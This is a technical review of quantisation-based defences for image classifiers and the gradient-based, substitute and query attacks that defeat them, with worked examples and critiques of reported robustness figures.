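### QuSecNets: fixed against learned thresholds

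Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018) tested learned thresholds as a defence in *QuSecNets*. They put a sum of sigmoids in front of a small image classifier and gave every pixel position its own quantiser. In one version the thresholds stayed evenly spaced, and in the other they were trained together with the network. They tried this because fixed rounding had unpredictable effects. It corrected the label of one attacked CIFAR-10 picture, an aeroplane that the network had classified as a ship. On an attacked handwritten 3, however, it raised the network's confidence in the wrong answer, 8, from 0.457 to 0.524.

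The sharpness was 50 for fixed thresholds and 5 for learned ones. At a sharpness of 5, the steep part of a step is 1.8 wide, almost twice the brightness range. With one threshold at 0.5, a black pixel maps to 0.08 and a white one to 0.92, with a gentle curve between them. Raising a black pixel by 0.3 raises the output by 0.19, so almost two thirds of the change passes through. At a sharpness of 50, the same change raises the output by less than 0.0001. The learned version therefore barely quantises, unless training moves its thresholds a long way.

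Learned thresholds did better than fixed ones in most of the comparisons on MNIST under FGSM. Khalid and colleagues attribute this to the learning, but the sharpness also differed between the two versions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of learning. Their printed formula for updating a threshold sums the terms for all of a pixel's thresholds, which would move them together and keep their spacing fixed, though this may be only a notational error.

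The attacks came from a standard software library. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, white-box FGSM reduced accuracy to 1.48% for the undefended network and 97.51% for the one with fixed thresholds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, the layer did not help in the same way, which the paper attributes to the images' sensitivity to rounding error. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change that fools a network, reduced undefended accuracy to zero. When the layer was used and changes were limited to 0.1 per pixel, accuracy under the white-box version of this attack was 88% on MNIST and 54% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped sharply when the limit rose to 0.2. The layer did little against the Jacobian saliency map attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

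None of these attacks was adaptive. The white-box attacker knew the network but did not replace the layer with a smoother function when computing gradients. The MNIST result is still more credible than the others, because few MNIST pixels start within 0.3 of a threshold at 0.5, and at a sharpness of 50 the gradients for those pixels remain usable even in 32-bit arithmetic. The main weakness of the MNIST test is that FGSM takes a single step. The 54% on CIFAR-10 is less credible, because many pixels in photographs lie near thresholds and the targeted version of the attack started from only ten pictures.

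### Spartan Networks: hard steps with a false derivative

*Spartan Networks* (Menet, Gagnon and colleagues, 2018) used hard steps and learned the thresholds with a straight-through estimator. In the simplest version, each filter in the first layer multiplies a pixel by a weight w, adds a bias b, and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero. For positive w this puts a threshold at −b/w, and several filters together can form a thermometer code. The backward pass replaces the step's derivative with that of another function, such as the arctangent.

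A second term in the training loss adds a penalty for every 1 the first layer outputs. This pushes the thresholds up, so that the layer passes on only the information needed for classification. In one network, training switched off two of the four filters in this way and reduced the input to black and white, which agrees with the finding by Xu's group that two levels suit MNIST.

Menet and colleagues tested only on MNIST, and only with FGSM images computed on a substitute network. At ε = 0.3, a Spartan network was about 20 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one on these images, but about half a point less accurate on clean images. For a bank's cheque reader, they used costs of $50 for an honest misreading and $8,999 for a malicious one, and calculated that the Spartan network would save money once about one misread cheque in 7,200 was malicious.

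One of their own results suggests that the attack was too weak for such a calculation. A network whose filters cut off at a brightness of 0.9 still resisted the attack at budgets above 0.5, where a strong enough attack reduces any classifier to chance accuracy. An attacker who knew the threshold could also exploit it easily without a gradient. Lowering every pixel by slightly more than 0.1 would bring even pure white below the cut-off, and the first layer would pass on a blank picture.

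### The same layer as a compressor

Learned soft quantisers have a stronger record in compression, where no attacker is trying to push values across the thresholds. *Trainable Bitwise Soft Quantization for Input Feature Compression* (Schrödter, Stenkamp and colleagues, 2026) uses one to shorten the messages sent by small battery-powered sensors. The sensor compares each measurement with a few thresholds and sends a short code to a server, where a neural network processes it.

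Their layer outputs each sigmoid separately instead of summing them, so K thresholds give K outputs for each measurement. After training, hard steps replace the sigmoids and the outputs become a thermometer code. Because the outputs are separate, the network can learn its own level values. If its first layer gives the outputs the weights w₁ to w_K and adds a bias b, a measurement above exactly m thresholds contributes b + w₁ + … + w_m. The levels can then have any spacing, and each first-layer neuron can use a different set. The sharpness of the sigmoids starts at 1 and grows exponentially to 1,000 or 10,000 by the end of training.

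Schrödter and colleagues compared the method with five other quantisers on six prediction tasks, such as house prices and wine quality, at 2 to 8 bits per measurement. It had the lowest average error in 26 of the 42 comparisons. It made the data 5 to 16 times smaller than 32-bit numbers would, without a statistically significant loss. Summing the sigmoids while still learning the thresholds increased the error by about 12% on average. Keeping the outputs separate but fixing the thresholds gave slightly better results on two tasks, but more than doubled the error on another. According to Schrödter and colleagues, learned thresholds generally did no better than fixed ones in earlier experiments by Yang's group.

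The paper contains no adversarial tests, and its way of choosing thresholds would be a poor starting point for a defence. It initially places them so that equal numbers of training values fall between adjacent thresholds, which crowds the thresholds together where the data are densest. This preserves information but also puts more values close enough to a threshold for an attacker to push them across it. Training may then move the thresholds, but only to reduce prediction error on clean data.

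## How attackers get gradients through a quantiser

A three-pixel example shows how plain PGD stalls on a step function. The classifier rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, multiplies the rounded values by the weights 2, 3 and −1.5, and adds a bias of −1. A negative score means one class and a positive score the other. An image with pixels 0.46, 0.10 and 0.55 rounds to 0, 0 and 1, so its score is −1.5 − 1 = −2.5. An attacker wants to make the score positive and may change each pixel by at most 0.06.

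A slight change to any pixel leaves the score at −2.5, so all three gradients are zero and PGD returns the picture unchanged. Starting from a random point within the budget makes the score positive only if the first pixel lands above the threshold and the third below it, which happens for one random start in 72.

A soft staircase can stall PGD too. Zheng and colleagues' MNIST setting has a single step with a sharpness of 1,000, which in theory gives every pixel a positive slope. In 32-bit arithmetic, only the first pixel's slope stays positive, and the other two become exactly zero. PGD therefore raises the first pixel to 0.52, leaves the other two unchanged, and ends with a score of −0.5. The attack fails even though a picture with a score of +1 lies within the budget.

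### Backward pass differentiable approximation

BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, finds that picture. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Round the current picture with the real quantiser T, run the network on the result, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the quantiser's output, which gives the gradient with respect to the rounded pixels.
3. Multiply this gradient by the derivative of a smooth stand-in g, instead of the derivative of T.
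4. Move the unrounded picture in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the budget.

The attacker keeps the unrounded picture between iterations, so small moves add up. With a step size of 0.01, the first pixel goes through 0.47, 0.48 and 0.49 without changing the score, and then crosses the threshold.

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, g(x) = x. Its derivative is 1, so step 3 drops out. If f is the network behind the quantiser, the attacker uses

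∇ₓ J(f(T(x))) ≈ ∇_z J(f(z)), evaluated at z = T(x)

This is again the straight-through estimator, which is reasonable here because T(x) is close to x and the staircase's average slope is 1. Individual attack steps can still move in the wrong direction, so BPDA often needs more iterations than PGD on an ordinary network. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations in their attacks.

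In the three-pixel example, the identity stand-in makes the gradient of the score equal to the weights. One step with the whole budget is enough:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.55 | |
| Rounded | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 |
| True gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Gradient with the identity stand-in | 2 | 3 | −1.5 | |
| Value after the attack | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.49 | |
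| Rounded after the attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Without the rounding layer, the same attack moves the score only from −0.605 to −0.215, and the classifier's answer stays the same. Here rounding made the model weaker because it turned two changes of 0.06 into two changes of 1. The result depends on the pixels' starting values. If the first and third had been 0.3 and 0.8, the attacker could not have pushed any pixel across the threshold, and rounding would have blocked the attack.

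Athalye and colleagues point out that BPDA also works on layers that already have derivatives. An attacker can run the soft staircase unchanged in the forward pass and replace it with the identity in the backward pass. All three pixels then move as in the table, and the score again ends at almost exactly +1.

### Why the forward pass should stay exact

An attacker could also use the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes. If the stand-in is the identity, this means attacking the network as if it had no quantiser. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding than using it only in the backward pass. It failed completely against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each picture before it is classified.

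An attacker who leaves out the rounding computes the loss and its gradient for a picture that the real network never receives. A unit deep in the network may be active when the first pixel is 0.46 and inactive when it is rounded to 0, so the gradients for the original and rounded pictures can point in different directions. The attacker can also misjudge when the attack has worked. The three-pixel classifier is linear, so the attack produces the same picture with or without the rounding, but an attacker who leaves it out calculates a score of −0.215 and wrongly concludes that the attack failed.

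The attack on colour-depth reduction in *Adversarial Example Defenses* leaves the rounding out of both the forward and backward passes and uses an optimiser to search for a small change that alters the label. After every step, it rounds the current image and checks whether the defended classifier gets it wrong. It repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the successful image closest to the original. The paper describes this as relying on the optimiser to find suitable images by chance, with no guarantee that it will.

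On MNIST, the attack needed an average Euclidean distance of 3.86 with two output levels, 1.69 with four and 1.43 with eight, compared with 1.38 without rounding. Rounding to eight or more levels made almost no difference by this measure.

These distances may overstate how much an attacker has to change a picture. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average distance of 0.945 against eight-level rounding alone, but 0.601 against the early feature-squeezing detector, which checked both a rounded and a smoothed copy. A picture that gets past this detector nearly always has to fool the network after rounding, so the attack on rounding alone missed adversarial pictures that were closer to the originals. The attack on the detector took its gradients from both the original and the smoothed copy, which may have helped it find changes that survive rounding better.

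An appendix to *Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how to search the rounded pictures directly. The attacker keeps a probability for every output level of each pixel and draws a rounded picture from these probabilities. The Gumbel-Softmax method makes the draw differentiable by adding random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and passing the result through a softmax. The attacker can then use the gradient to adjust the probabilities in favour of levels that fool the classifier.

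This search succeeded on every picture, but the distances were larger, at about 7.5 on MNIST with two levels and 2.32 on CIFAR-10 with eight. Most of the CIFAR-10 distance comes from the rounding itself, since rounding the clean pictures moves them by 2.27, close to the 2.29 expected if pixel values were evenly spread. An attacker could shorten these distances by moving each original pixel just far enough to round to its chosen level.

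### A closer stand-in

Chen and colleagues replaced the identity with their version of the softmax-weighted average of the output levels:

g(x) = Σ c · e^(−γ|x−c|) / Σ e^(−γ|x−c|)

The constant γ sets the sharpness of g. With the levels 0 and 1, g is the sigmoid σ(2γ(x − 0.5)). If γ is very large, the gradient vanishes almost everywhere again. As γ approaches zero, g becomes almost a straight line, so its slope is nearly the same for every pixel, as with the identity.

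The attacker needs a value between these extremes. Chen's group set γ to 10 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and to 0.1 for colour pictures. They give their budgets for the colour pictures on a 0 to 255 scale. If their distances use the same scale, a γ of 0.1 corresponds to 25.5 on a 0 to 1 scale.

With γ = 10, the softmax stand-in gives the score in the three-pixel example a gradient of about 8.6 for the first pixel, 0.02 for the second and −5.9 for the third. The first and third pixels are the two that can cross the threshold. The second is much too far away to cross, but the identity gives it the largest gradient because that pixel has the largest weight.

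When the quantiser rounds each value separately, PGD with a limit on each pixel takes exactly the same steps with the softmax stand-in as with the identity. This form of PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and the softmax stand-in's positive slope leaves that sign unchanged. The exception is when the slope becomes so small that the computer stores it as zero, which a soft stand-in avoids.

The size of the gradient matters when the attacker has a limit on the total Euclidean change. To push both useful pixels across the threshold, a single gradient step must be 0.130 long with the identity as the stand-in, but only 0.088 with the softmax. The shortest possible change is 0.064. A stand-in that is too sharp does worse than either. With γ = 100, the first pixel's gradient is about ten times the third's, so a step that moves the third pixel by the necessary 0.05 also moves the first by 0.49.

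The closer stand-in can also change the direction of PGD when the quantiser rounds whole colours instead of separate red, green and blue values. With such a quantiser, changing a pixel's red value can change its rounded green and blue values too, which the identity leaves out. Chen and colleagues also tested quantisers of this kind, with sets of colours chosen to suit the data.

### Gradients that vanish at the output

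Gradients can also disappear at the network's output. A classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. With the usual training loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is p − y, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit 120 higher than the other. The other class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. The computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1 and 0, so p − y is zero, and so is the gradient at every pixel.

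Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, restore the gradient by multiplying all the logits by a positive constant β before the softmax. This preserves the order of the logits, so the network's predictions don't change. With β = 0.05, a difference of 120 between the two classes' logits becomes 6, the less likely class gets a probability of about 0.25%, and the gradient no longer vanishes.

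There are two proposed ways of choosing β. The first measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the pixels and sets β to the inverse of the average response. It then reduces β if the correct class would otherwise get a probability above 0.99. The second tries a range of values and picks the one that makes the loss gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image.

Gupta and Ajanthan tested the method on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. Ordinary PGD reduced one network's accuracy to 26.98%, or to 17.91% with 20 random restarts. With rescaled logits, PGD reduced it to zero from a single start. Another network, which also rounded its activations to two values, fell from 78.01% to 0.02% or less. Rescaling reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with binary weights only from 41.34% to 40.67%, which suggests that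 most of its measured robustness did not come from vanishing gradients at the output.

Rescaling cannot replace BPDA against a hard rounding layer, because multiplying a zero gradient by β still gives zero. Gupta and Ajanthan acknowledge this limit. Their networks rounded weights and activations, not inputs. To train the networks with rounded activations, they had used a straight-through estimator, which already provides a stand-in derivative.

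Rescaling can help an attacker against a soft staircase. If the layer's slope at a pixel is 10⁻²⁸ and the gradient arriving from the network is 10⁻¹⁵, their product is 10⁻⁴³, which many computers store as zero. If rescaling raises the network's gradient to 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻³¹, and PGD again has a direction to follow. The attacker still needs BPDA for pixels where the computed slope is itself zero.

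### Attacking a substitute network

An attacker can avoid the quantiser by training a differentiable copy of the classifier and attacking the copy. The earlier substitute attack trained its copy on the target's labels. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, assume that the attacker can also read the target's logits, which carry much more information than labels. They take the pictures they want to attack, add random noise of several strengths, and record the target's logits for each noisy version. They then train the copy to reproduce those logits. They run the Carlini–Wagner attack on the copy, test each intermediate picture on the real target and, of those that fool it, keep the one closest to the original.

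Training on noisy pictures improves the copy considerably. On an undefended MNIST network, the attack needed an average Euclidean change of 1.57 when the copy was trained with noise and 3.10 without it. An attack using the target's own gradients needed 1.25. The noise should be especially useful against a quantiser because it moves pixels across thresholds. The recorded logits then reflect how the target responds to those crossings, information that its zero gradient doesn't provide.

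The method fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding on all 100 pictures tried, while an attack using a substitute trained on labels alone succeeded on 1% at a limit of 8/255. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first attack had no per-pixel limit. Its average Euclidean change was 2.79, whereas changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives only 1.74, so at least some of the successful pictures must exceed the 8/255 limit. The labels-only attack still looks much weaker when allowed larger changes. It succeeded on 69% of the pictures at 64/255, with an average Euclidean change of 13.12.

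### Attacks that use only queries

A query attack needs only the target's outputs, not its gradient or a copy of it. Some query attacks still estimate the gradient by changing a pixel very slightly and measuring how the output changes. With a staircase quantiser, this estimate is usually zero, like the true gradient, because the staircase is flat between jumps. An attack can avoid this by making larger changes that cross a jump.

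*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang et al., 2018) uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with six copies of the picture, each with different random noise within the budget, and rates each copy by how strongly the target favours the wrong class that the attacker wants. It keeps the best copy unchanged and replaces each of the others with a mixture of two copies, choosing highly rated ones more often. It then adds fresh noise to a few pixels, clips the result to the budget, and repeats until a copy succeeds. In the CIFAR-10 attack, the fresh noise can be as large as the whole budget, so it can move a pixel across a threshold in a single step.

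At a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, the attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 96.5% of the pictures, and its successful attempts took a median of 804 queries. With rounding in front of the network, the attack still succeeded on 93%, but the median rose to 2,796 queries, about three and a half times as many.

Alzantot and colleagues write that "3 bits were reduced" in that test, which could mean that the rounding kept three bits or removed three. If it removed three, 32 levels remained, too many to offer much protection at this budget. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) describes a later attack of the same general kind. On pictures rounded to three bits, that attack succeeded on 99.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 100% of ImageNet pictures.

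Query attacks can miss adversarial images that a repaired gradient attack finds. Gupta and Ajanthan tried Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, on a network with binary weights and activations. The network kept 21.45% accuracy under Square Attack, but at most 0.04% under PGD with rescaled logits. Testing with query attacks alone may therefore greatly overestimate a network's robustness.

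### Bit-depth reduction on ImageNet

The best-known test of rounding on large photographs comes from Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. They compared five ways of altering a picture before classifying it:

- cropping and rescaling it
- reducing its bit depth to 3 bits, or eight levels
- compressing it with JPEG
- dropping random pixels and reconstructing a smooth picture from the rest, called total variance minimisation
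- quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean ones

In most experiments by Guo's group, the attacker computed the perturbations on an ordinary network and did not know about the transformation. All five transformations weakened the attacks, and they worked much better when the group retrained the network on transformed images.

Bit-depth reduction did poorly once the attacker had access to the retrained network, even though the attacker did not know about the rounding, left it out of both the forward and backward passes, and did not check the rounded result. Guo and colleagues called bit-depth reduction and JPEG weak defences in this setting, while networks with the other three transformations classified up to half of the attacked pictures correctly. They suspected randomness made the difference, since rounding and JPEG always change a given picture in the same way.

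Athalye and colleagues then attacked the defences with full knowledge of them. They used BPDA with the identity stand-in against bit-depth reduction and JPEG. Against cropping, they averaged the gradient over many random crops, a method called expectation over transformation. Total variance minimisation and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so attacking them required both methods.

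The attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the chosen wrong label every time, using a perturbation whose Euclidean norm was about 1% of the image's. Athalye and colleagues report these figures for the strongest of the defences and give no separate result for bit-depth reduction. Bit-depth reduction probably did no better, given how weak Guo's group had already found it.

Some query attacks have been tested against rounding alone. Alzantot and colleagues fooled an ImageNet network behind bit-depth reduction on 95% of pictures at a budget of 0.05, with a median of 16,301 queries. Without the defence, they succeeded on every picture, with a median of 11,081. ZOO, an older query attack that estimates gradients from very small changes to the input, succeeded on only 8% with rounding, but on only 18% without it. The same paper reports 89% success against JPEG, but at three times the budget,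 so the results don't show which defence is stronger.

Chen and colleagues tested eight-level rounding on ImageNet with their softmax stand-in. Accuracy under attack was 30.8% with rounding and 27.5% without it. The attack took a single step with a budget of 1/255, so this small advantage might disappear under a longer attack.

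## Training a soft-quantisation network on clean and noisy data

Zheng and colleagues proposed the soft staircase as part of a replacement for adversarial training. They put the layer in front of an ordinary network, trained the network on pictures with random noise added, and reported robustness comparable to that of adversarial training in most of their tests, with a small fraction of the computation. They posted the paper on 10 October 2018, and Zheng withdrew it on 19 October. The withdrawn version contains an argument for why such training should work and tests on three datasets, so readers can check the argument against the results.

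### From an attack to a gradient penalty

The argument begins with the inner maximum of adversarial training, the search for the perturbation δ that raises the loss J most. For a small δ, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times the perturbation, added up over all input values:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σ δᵢ · ∂J/∂xᵢ

An attacker gets the most out of this sum by moving every value by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. The loss then rises by

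ε · Σ |∂J/∂xᵢ| = ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁

The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Adversarial training therefore roughly amounts to minimising J + ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁, which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large input gradients. PGD takes many small steps, and each step of size s raises the loss by about s times the gradient norm at its starting point, so Zheng's group wanted the norm to be small across the input space, not just at the training images.

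A trainer could add the penalty to the loss directly. However, the penalty consists of gradients, so lowering it means differentiating a gradient, which takes extra passes through the network. The staircase S looked like a cheaper way to the same end. With z = S(x) as the input to the network behind the layer, the chain rule gives

‖∇ₓJ‖₁ = Σ S′(xᵢ) · |∂J/∂zᵢ|

The slope S′ is close to zero except in the narrow steep parts around the thresholds, so most terms in the sum disappear without any penalty.

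Random noise is supposed to take care of the steep parts. During training, each input value moves up or down by a random amount, drawn uniformly from a fixed range. If all of a picture's values lie far from the thresholds, its noisy copies look almost the same as the original once they have passed through the staircase, and training has nothing more to correct once the network classifies the original correctly. If some values lie near a threshold, the noise scatters the copies on both sides of it. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one nearby point x₀ has almost zero loss. The loss at a noisy copy x′ is then roughly the gradient added up along a path between the two points:

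J(x′) ≈ ∫ ∇ₓJ · dx, from x₀ to x′

Training lowers J(x′), and the paper concludes that the gradient between x and x′ must also become small. It compares the method to stability training, which adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs for a picture and its noisy copy. The method omits this penalty to save computation.

### The recipes

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
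| Network behind the layer | Two convolutional layers and a fully connected one | Five residual units and a fully connected layer | Inception v3, already trained |
| Steps (K) | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Sharpness (α) | 1,000 | 25,500 | 10,000 |
| Noise on each value | ±0.3 | ±16/255 | ±8/255 |
| Budget in the tests | 0.3 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Training | 50,000 updates, 100 pictures each | 80,000 updates, 128 pictures each | Fine-tuning |
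| Time on one graphics card | 5 minutes | 9 hours | Under 2 days |
| Time for adversarial training | 2 hours | Over 3 days | Over 1,500 days (estimate) |

Training this way takes about 24 times less computation than adversarial training on MNIST and at least eight times less on CIFAR-10. The reduction comes from leaving out the attack, so any other method that trains without attacks would achieve the same reduction. The soft-quantisation layer itself adds almost no computation.

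The ImageNet estimate is rough, and probably much too high given how many ImageNet models researchers have since trained adversarially. Mądry's group had used about 9 million adversarial images on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues assumed that ImageNet would need at least 100 times as many, and multiplied by the time their graphics card took to run a 10-step attack.

### The reported results

Zheng and colleagues ran two white-box attacks on each network. The first was PGD through the soft layer, with 100 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets. In the second, which they call BPDA, they replaced the layer with the identity function.

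| Dataset and budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under their BPDA | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.49% | 87.32% | About 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.01% | 34.43% | 46.62% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 32.58% | 22.58% | Not tested |

On MNIST, the network also beat adversarial training under BPDA at perturbation budgets below 0.1. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 73.44%, compared with 77.98% for the original Inception network, whose accuracy fell to 5.97% under PGD. The correct class was among the soft-quantisation network's top five predictions for 65.58% of images under BPDA, compared with 10.46% for the original network under PGD.

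The paper describes the method as comparable to adversarial training in most cases, which is generous for CIFAR-10, where the network was about 12 points worse. To the knowledge of Zheng's group, the network still had the second-best white-box result on CIFAR-10 among defences from two leading 2018 conferences, behind adversarial training.

In an appendix, the paper varies the number of steps and the sharpness on CIFAR-10 only. It leaves out MNIST as atypical, because turning the digits black and white already defends them well, and ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation. The number of steps mattered most. More steps kept the images clearer and raised clean accuracy, but lowered accuracy under BPDA. Raising the sharpness from 25,500 to 2,550,000 slightly lowered robustness, which the paper takes as weak evidence that near-infinite gradients make training unstable.

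The paper gives conflicting advice on how many steps to use. The main text calls two steps a good setting for CIFAR-10 and reports its results with two, but the appendix recommends four at the same sharpness. If pixel values are evenly spread, going from two steps to four doubles the number of values an attacker can push across a threshold, from about 385 to about 771 of the 3,072 in an image, and halves the size of each jump. The recommendation of four steps probably reflects a greater emphasis on clean accuracy.

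### Why a small gradient does not limit the attack

The penalty ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁ estimates the increase in loss well only if the gradient stays about the same over the distance the attacker moves, and on a staircase the gradient changes enormously. In the CIFAR-10 setting, for example, one threshold lies at 63.75 on the 0 to 255 scale. The layer's slope at a pixel value of 60 is so small that the linear estimate predicts an output change of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ when the pixel is raised by 8. The actual change is 0.5, half the brightness range.

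Because the staircase's average slope is 1, the layer leaves the gradient's average ℓ1 norm about the same for evenly spread values, but concentrates it in a few pixels. For a single pixel value, the gradient is nearly zero almost everywhere, but a picture contains thousands of values. With the CIFAR-10 setting, a noisy training picture has on average about two values in a steep part of the staircase, and nearly nine pictures in ten have at least one. A 299 by 299 colour picture for Inception has about 2,000 such values.

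The two-case argument about noise has the same problem, because hardly any picture has all its values far from the thresholds. If we again assume that values are evenly spread, noise of ±16/255 pushes an average of about 193 values in a CIFAR-10 picture across a threshold, so nearly every picture belongs to the harder case.

In that case the argument relies on a path integral, which can be small even if the gradient is large at some points, because the loss can rise steeply along part of the path and fall again before the end. Low loss at the noisy copies is evidence about those copies and the points near them, but the attacker can choose a different point.

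There are far too many such points to cover in training. The roughly 385 values within reach of an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can combine into about 10¹¹⁶ different rounded pictures, while the recipe's 80,000 updates use each of the 50,000 training pictures about 205 times. This does not prove that the method fails, because networks generalise from their training examples. But the robustness has to come from that generalisation, because the procedure lacks the search for harmful combinations that adversarial training performs at every update.

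On MNIST, the argument depends much less on the noise. The layer has a single threshold at 0.5, the noise covers the attacker's whole range, and Chen and colleagues counted only about 47 pixels within the attacker's reach in the median image. The network also loses little from rounding. The MNIST result may therefore be due more to the digits than to the training. Zheng's group found that a soft-quantisation network trained without noise also scored slightly higher than adversarial training under PGD.

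### What the two attacks measured

The gap between the two attacks is direct evidence of gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, an attack that ignored the layer found adversarial images for at least another 43.6% of the test set, all within the same budget, so PGD could in principle have found them too. The 78.01% is also too high to be credible, since the most robust of the 98 models in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28% after several more years of research.

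The size of the gap also fits the effect of 32-bit arithmetic, which can round the layer's slope to zero. If pixel values were evenly spread and α applied to values between 0 and 1, about 10% of values would keep a nonzero slope with the MNIST setting, 8% with the ImageNet setting and 0.8% with the CIFAR-10 setting. The corresponding gaps between PGD and BPDA are 11, 10 and 44 points, so the gap was largest where the fewest values would keep a nonzero slope. However, three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and MNIST pixels are far from evenly spread.

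Testing a softer layer with plain PGD would have been a simple check for gradient masking. The appendix includes networks with a sharpness of only 255, tested under BPDA. With two steps, such a layer would have a nonzero slope for about 63% of values, giving PGD far more usable gradients. If accuracy under PGD had dropped steeply at this lower sharpness while accuracy under BPDA stayed about the same, that would have suggested masking.

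The BPDA results are only upper estimates, and probably loose ones. Zheng and colleagues describe substituting x for S(x) and running PGD on the network behind the layer. This leaves the staircase out of both the forward and backward passes, which is the less effective form of the attack described earlier. This form fits particularly poorly here because the network was trained only on pictures that had passed through the staircase, while the attack took its gradients from pictures that had not.

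This was the only adaptive attack in the paper, though the group ran it with two losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They correctly noted that methods for attacking randomised defences did not apply, since the layer behaves the same way every time. But they could have kept the exact forward pass, used a closer stand-in or searched with queries. No one else appears to have published an attack on the network, so its true robust accuracy is unknown. It is at most 34.43% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the test set, and could be far lower.

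Similar defences give some idea of how far such figures can fall. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested two methods that take little compute and also train on noisy images without attacking them. Both add a penalty on the logits. Logit squeezing discourages large logits, and clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for different images. Neither method uses a rounding layer, so every attack had ordinary gradients.

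| MNIST network, budget 0.3 | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The loss surfaces of the low-compute networks had many local peaks where PGD could get stuck, and for some images it found an adversarial example only from a lucky starting point. A single run of a query attack did not reveal the problem either, leaving the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at twice the usual budget, Mosbach and colleagues reduced the accuracy of logit squeezing from 27.0% to 1.7%. A staircase adds many more places for an attack to get stuck, so the 87.32% that Zheng's group reported on MNIST should be tested from many starting points before anyone relies on it.

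*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, compares thirteen training methods, one of which draws 20 random perturbations of each picture and concentrates on those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the resulting network kept 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD but none under a 20-step attack with a different loss. The soft-quantisation network's accuracy under its BPDA attack was almost the same as the PGD figure, and it may also overstate the network's robustness.

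### What random noise contributes by itself

Zhang and colleagues also tested the noise without a quantiser, which helps separate the effects of the two parts of the 2018 recipe. They trained the same standard network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The noise was uniform within ±8/255, half the range in the soft-quantisation recipe.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Kept under random noise of ±0.12 | Time per pass through the data |
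|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 47.07% | 3 seconds |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 70.48% | 3 seconds |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 49.46% | 46.34% | 94.85% | 30 seconds |

The fifth column gives the average chance that a correctly classified picture keeps its label when random noise is added. Noise training raises this chance considerably and lowers clean accuracy by less than a point, but it gives no measurable protection against an attacker. Adversarial training protects better even against random noise, but it lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. The pattern also held for five vision transformers, a different type of network, whose accuracy under AutoAttack fell to zero after noise training.

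Training on heavier noise works somewhat better. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained networks on Gaussian noise with standard deviations up to 0.4, or about 100 brightness steps. This moderately increased the distance to the nearest adversarial picture that PGD could find, though less than adversarial training did. The 2026 paper *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* reports that adding structured noise inside a network also helps, but less than adversarial training.

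Ford and colleagues explain the link between noise and attacks with a linear classifier. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ makes the classifier wrong with probability μ, the nearest error lies at a Euclidean distance of

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away. Their measurements on real networks came close to this formula.

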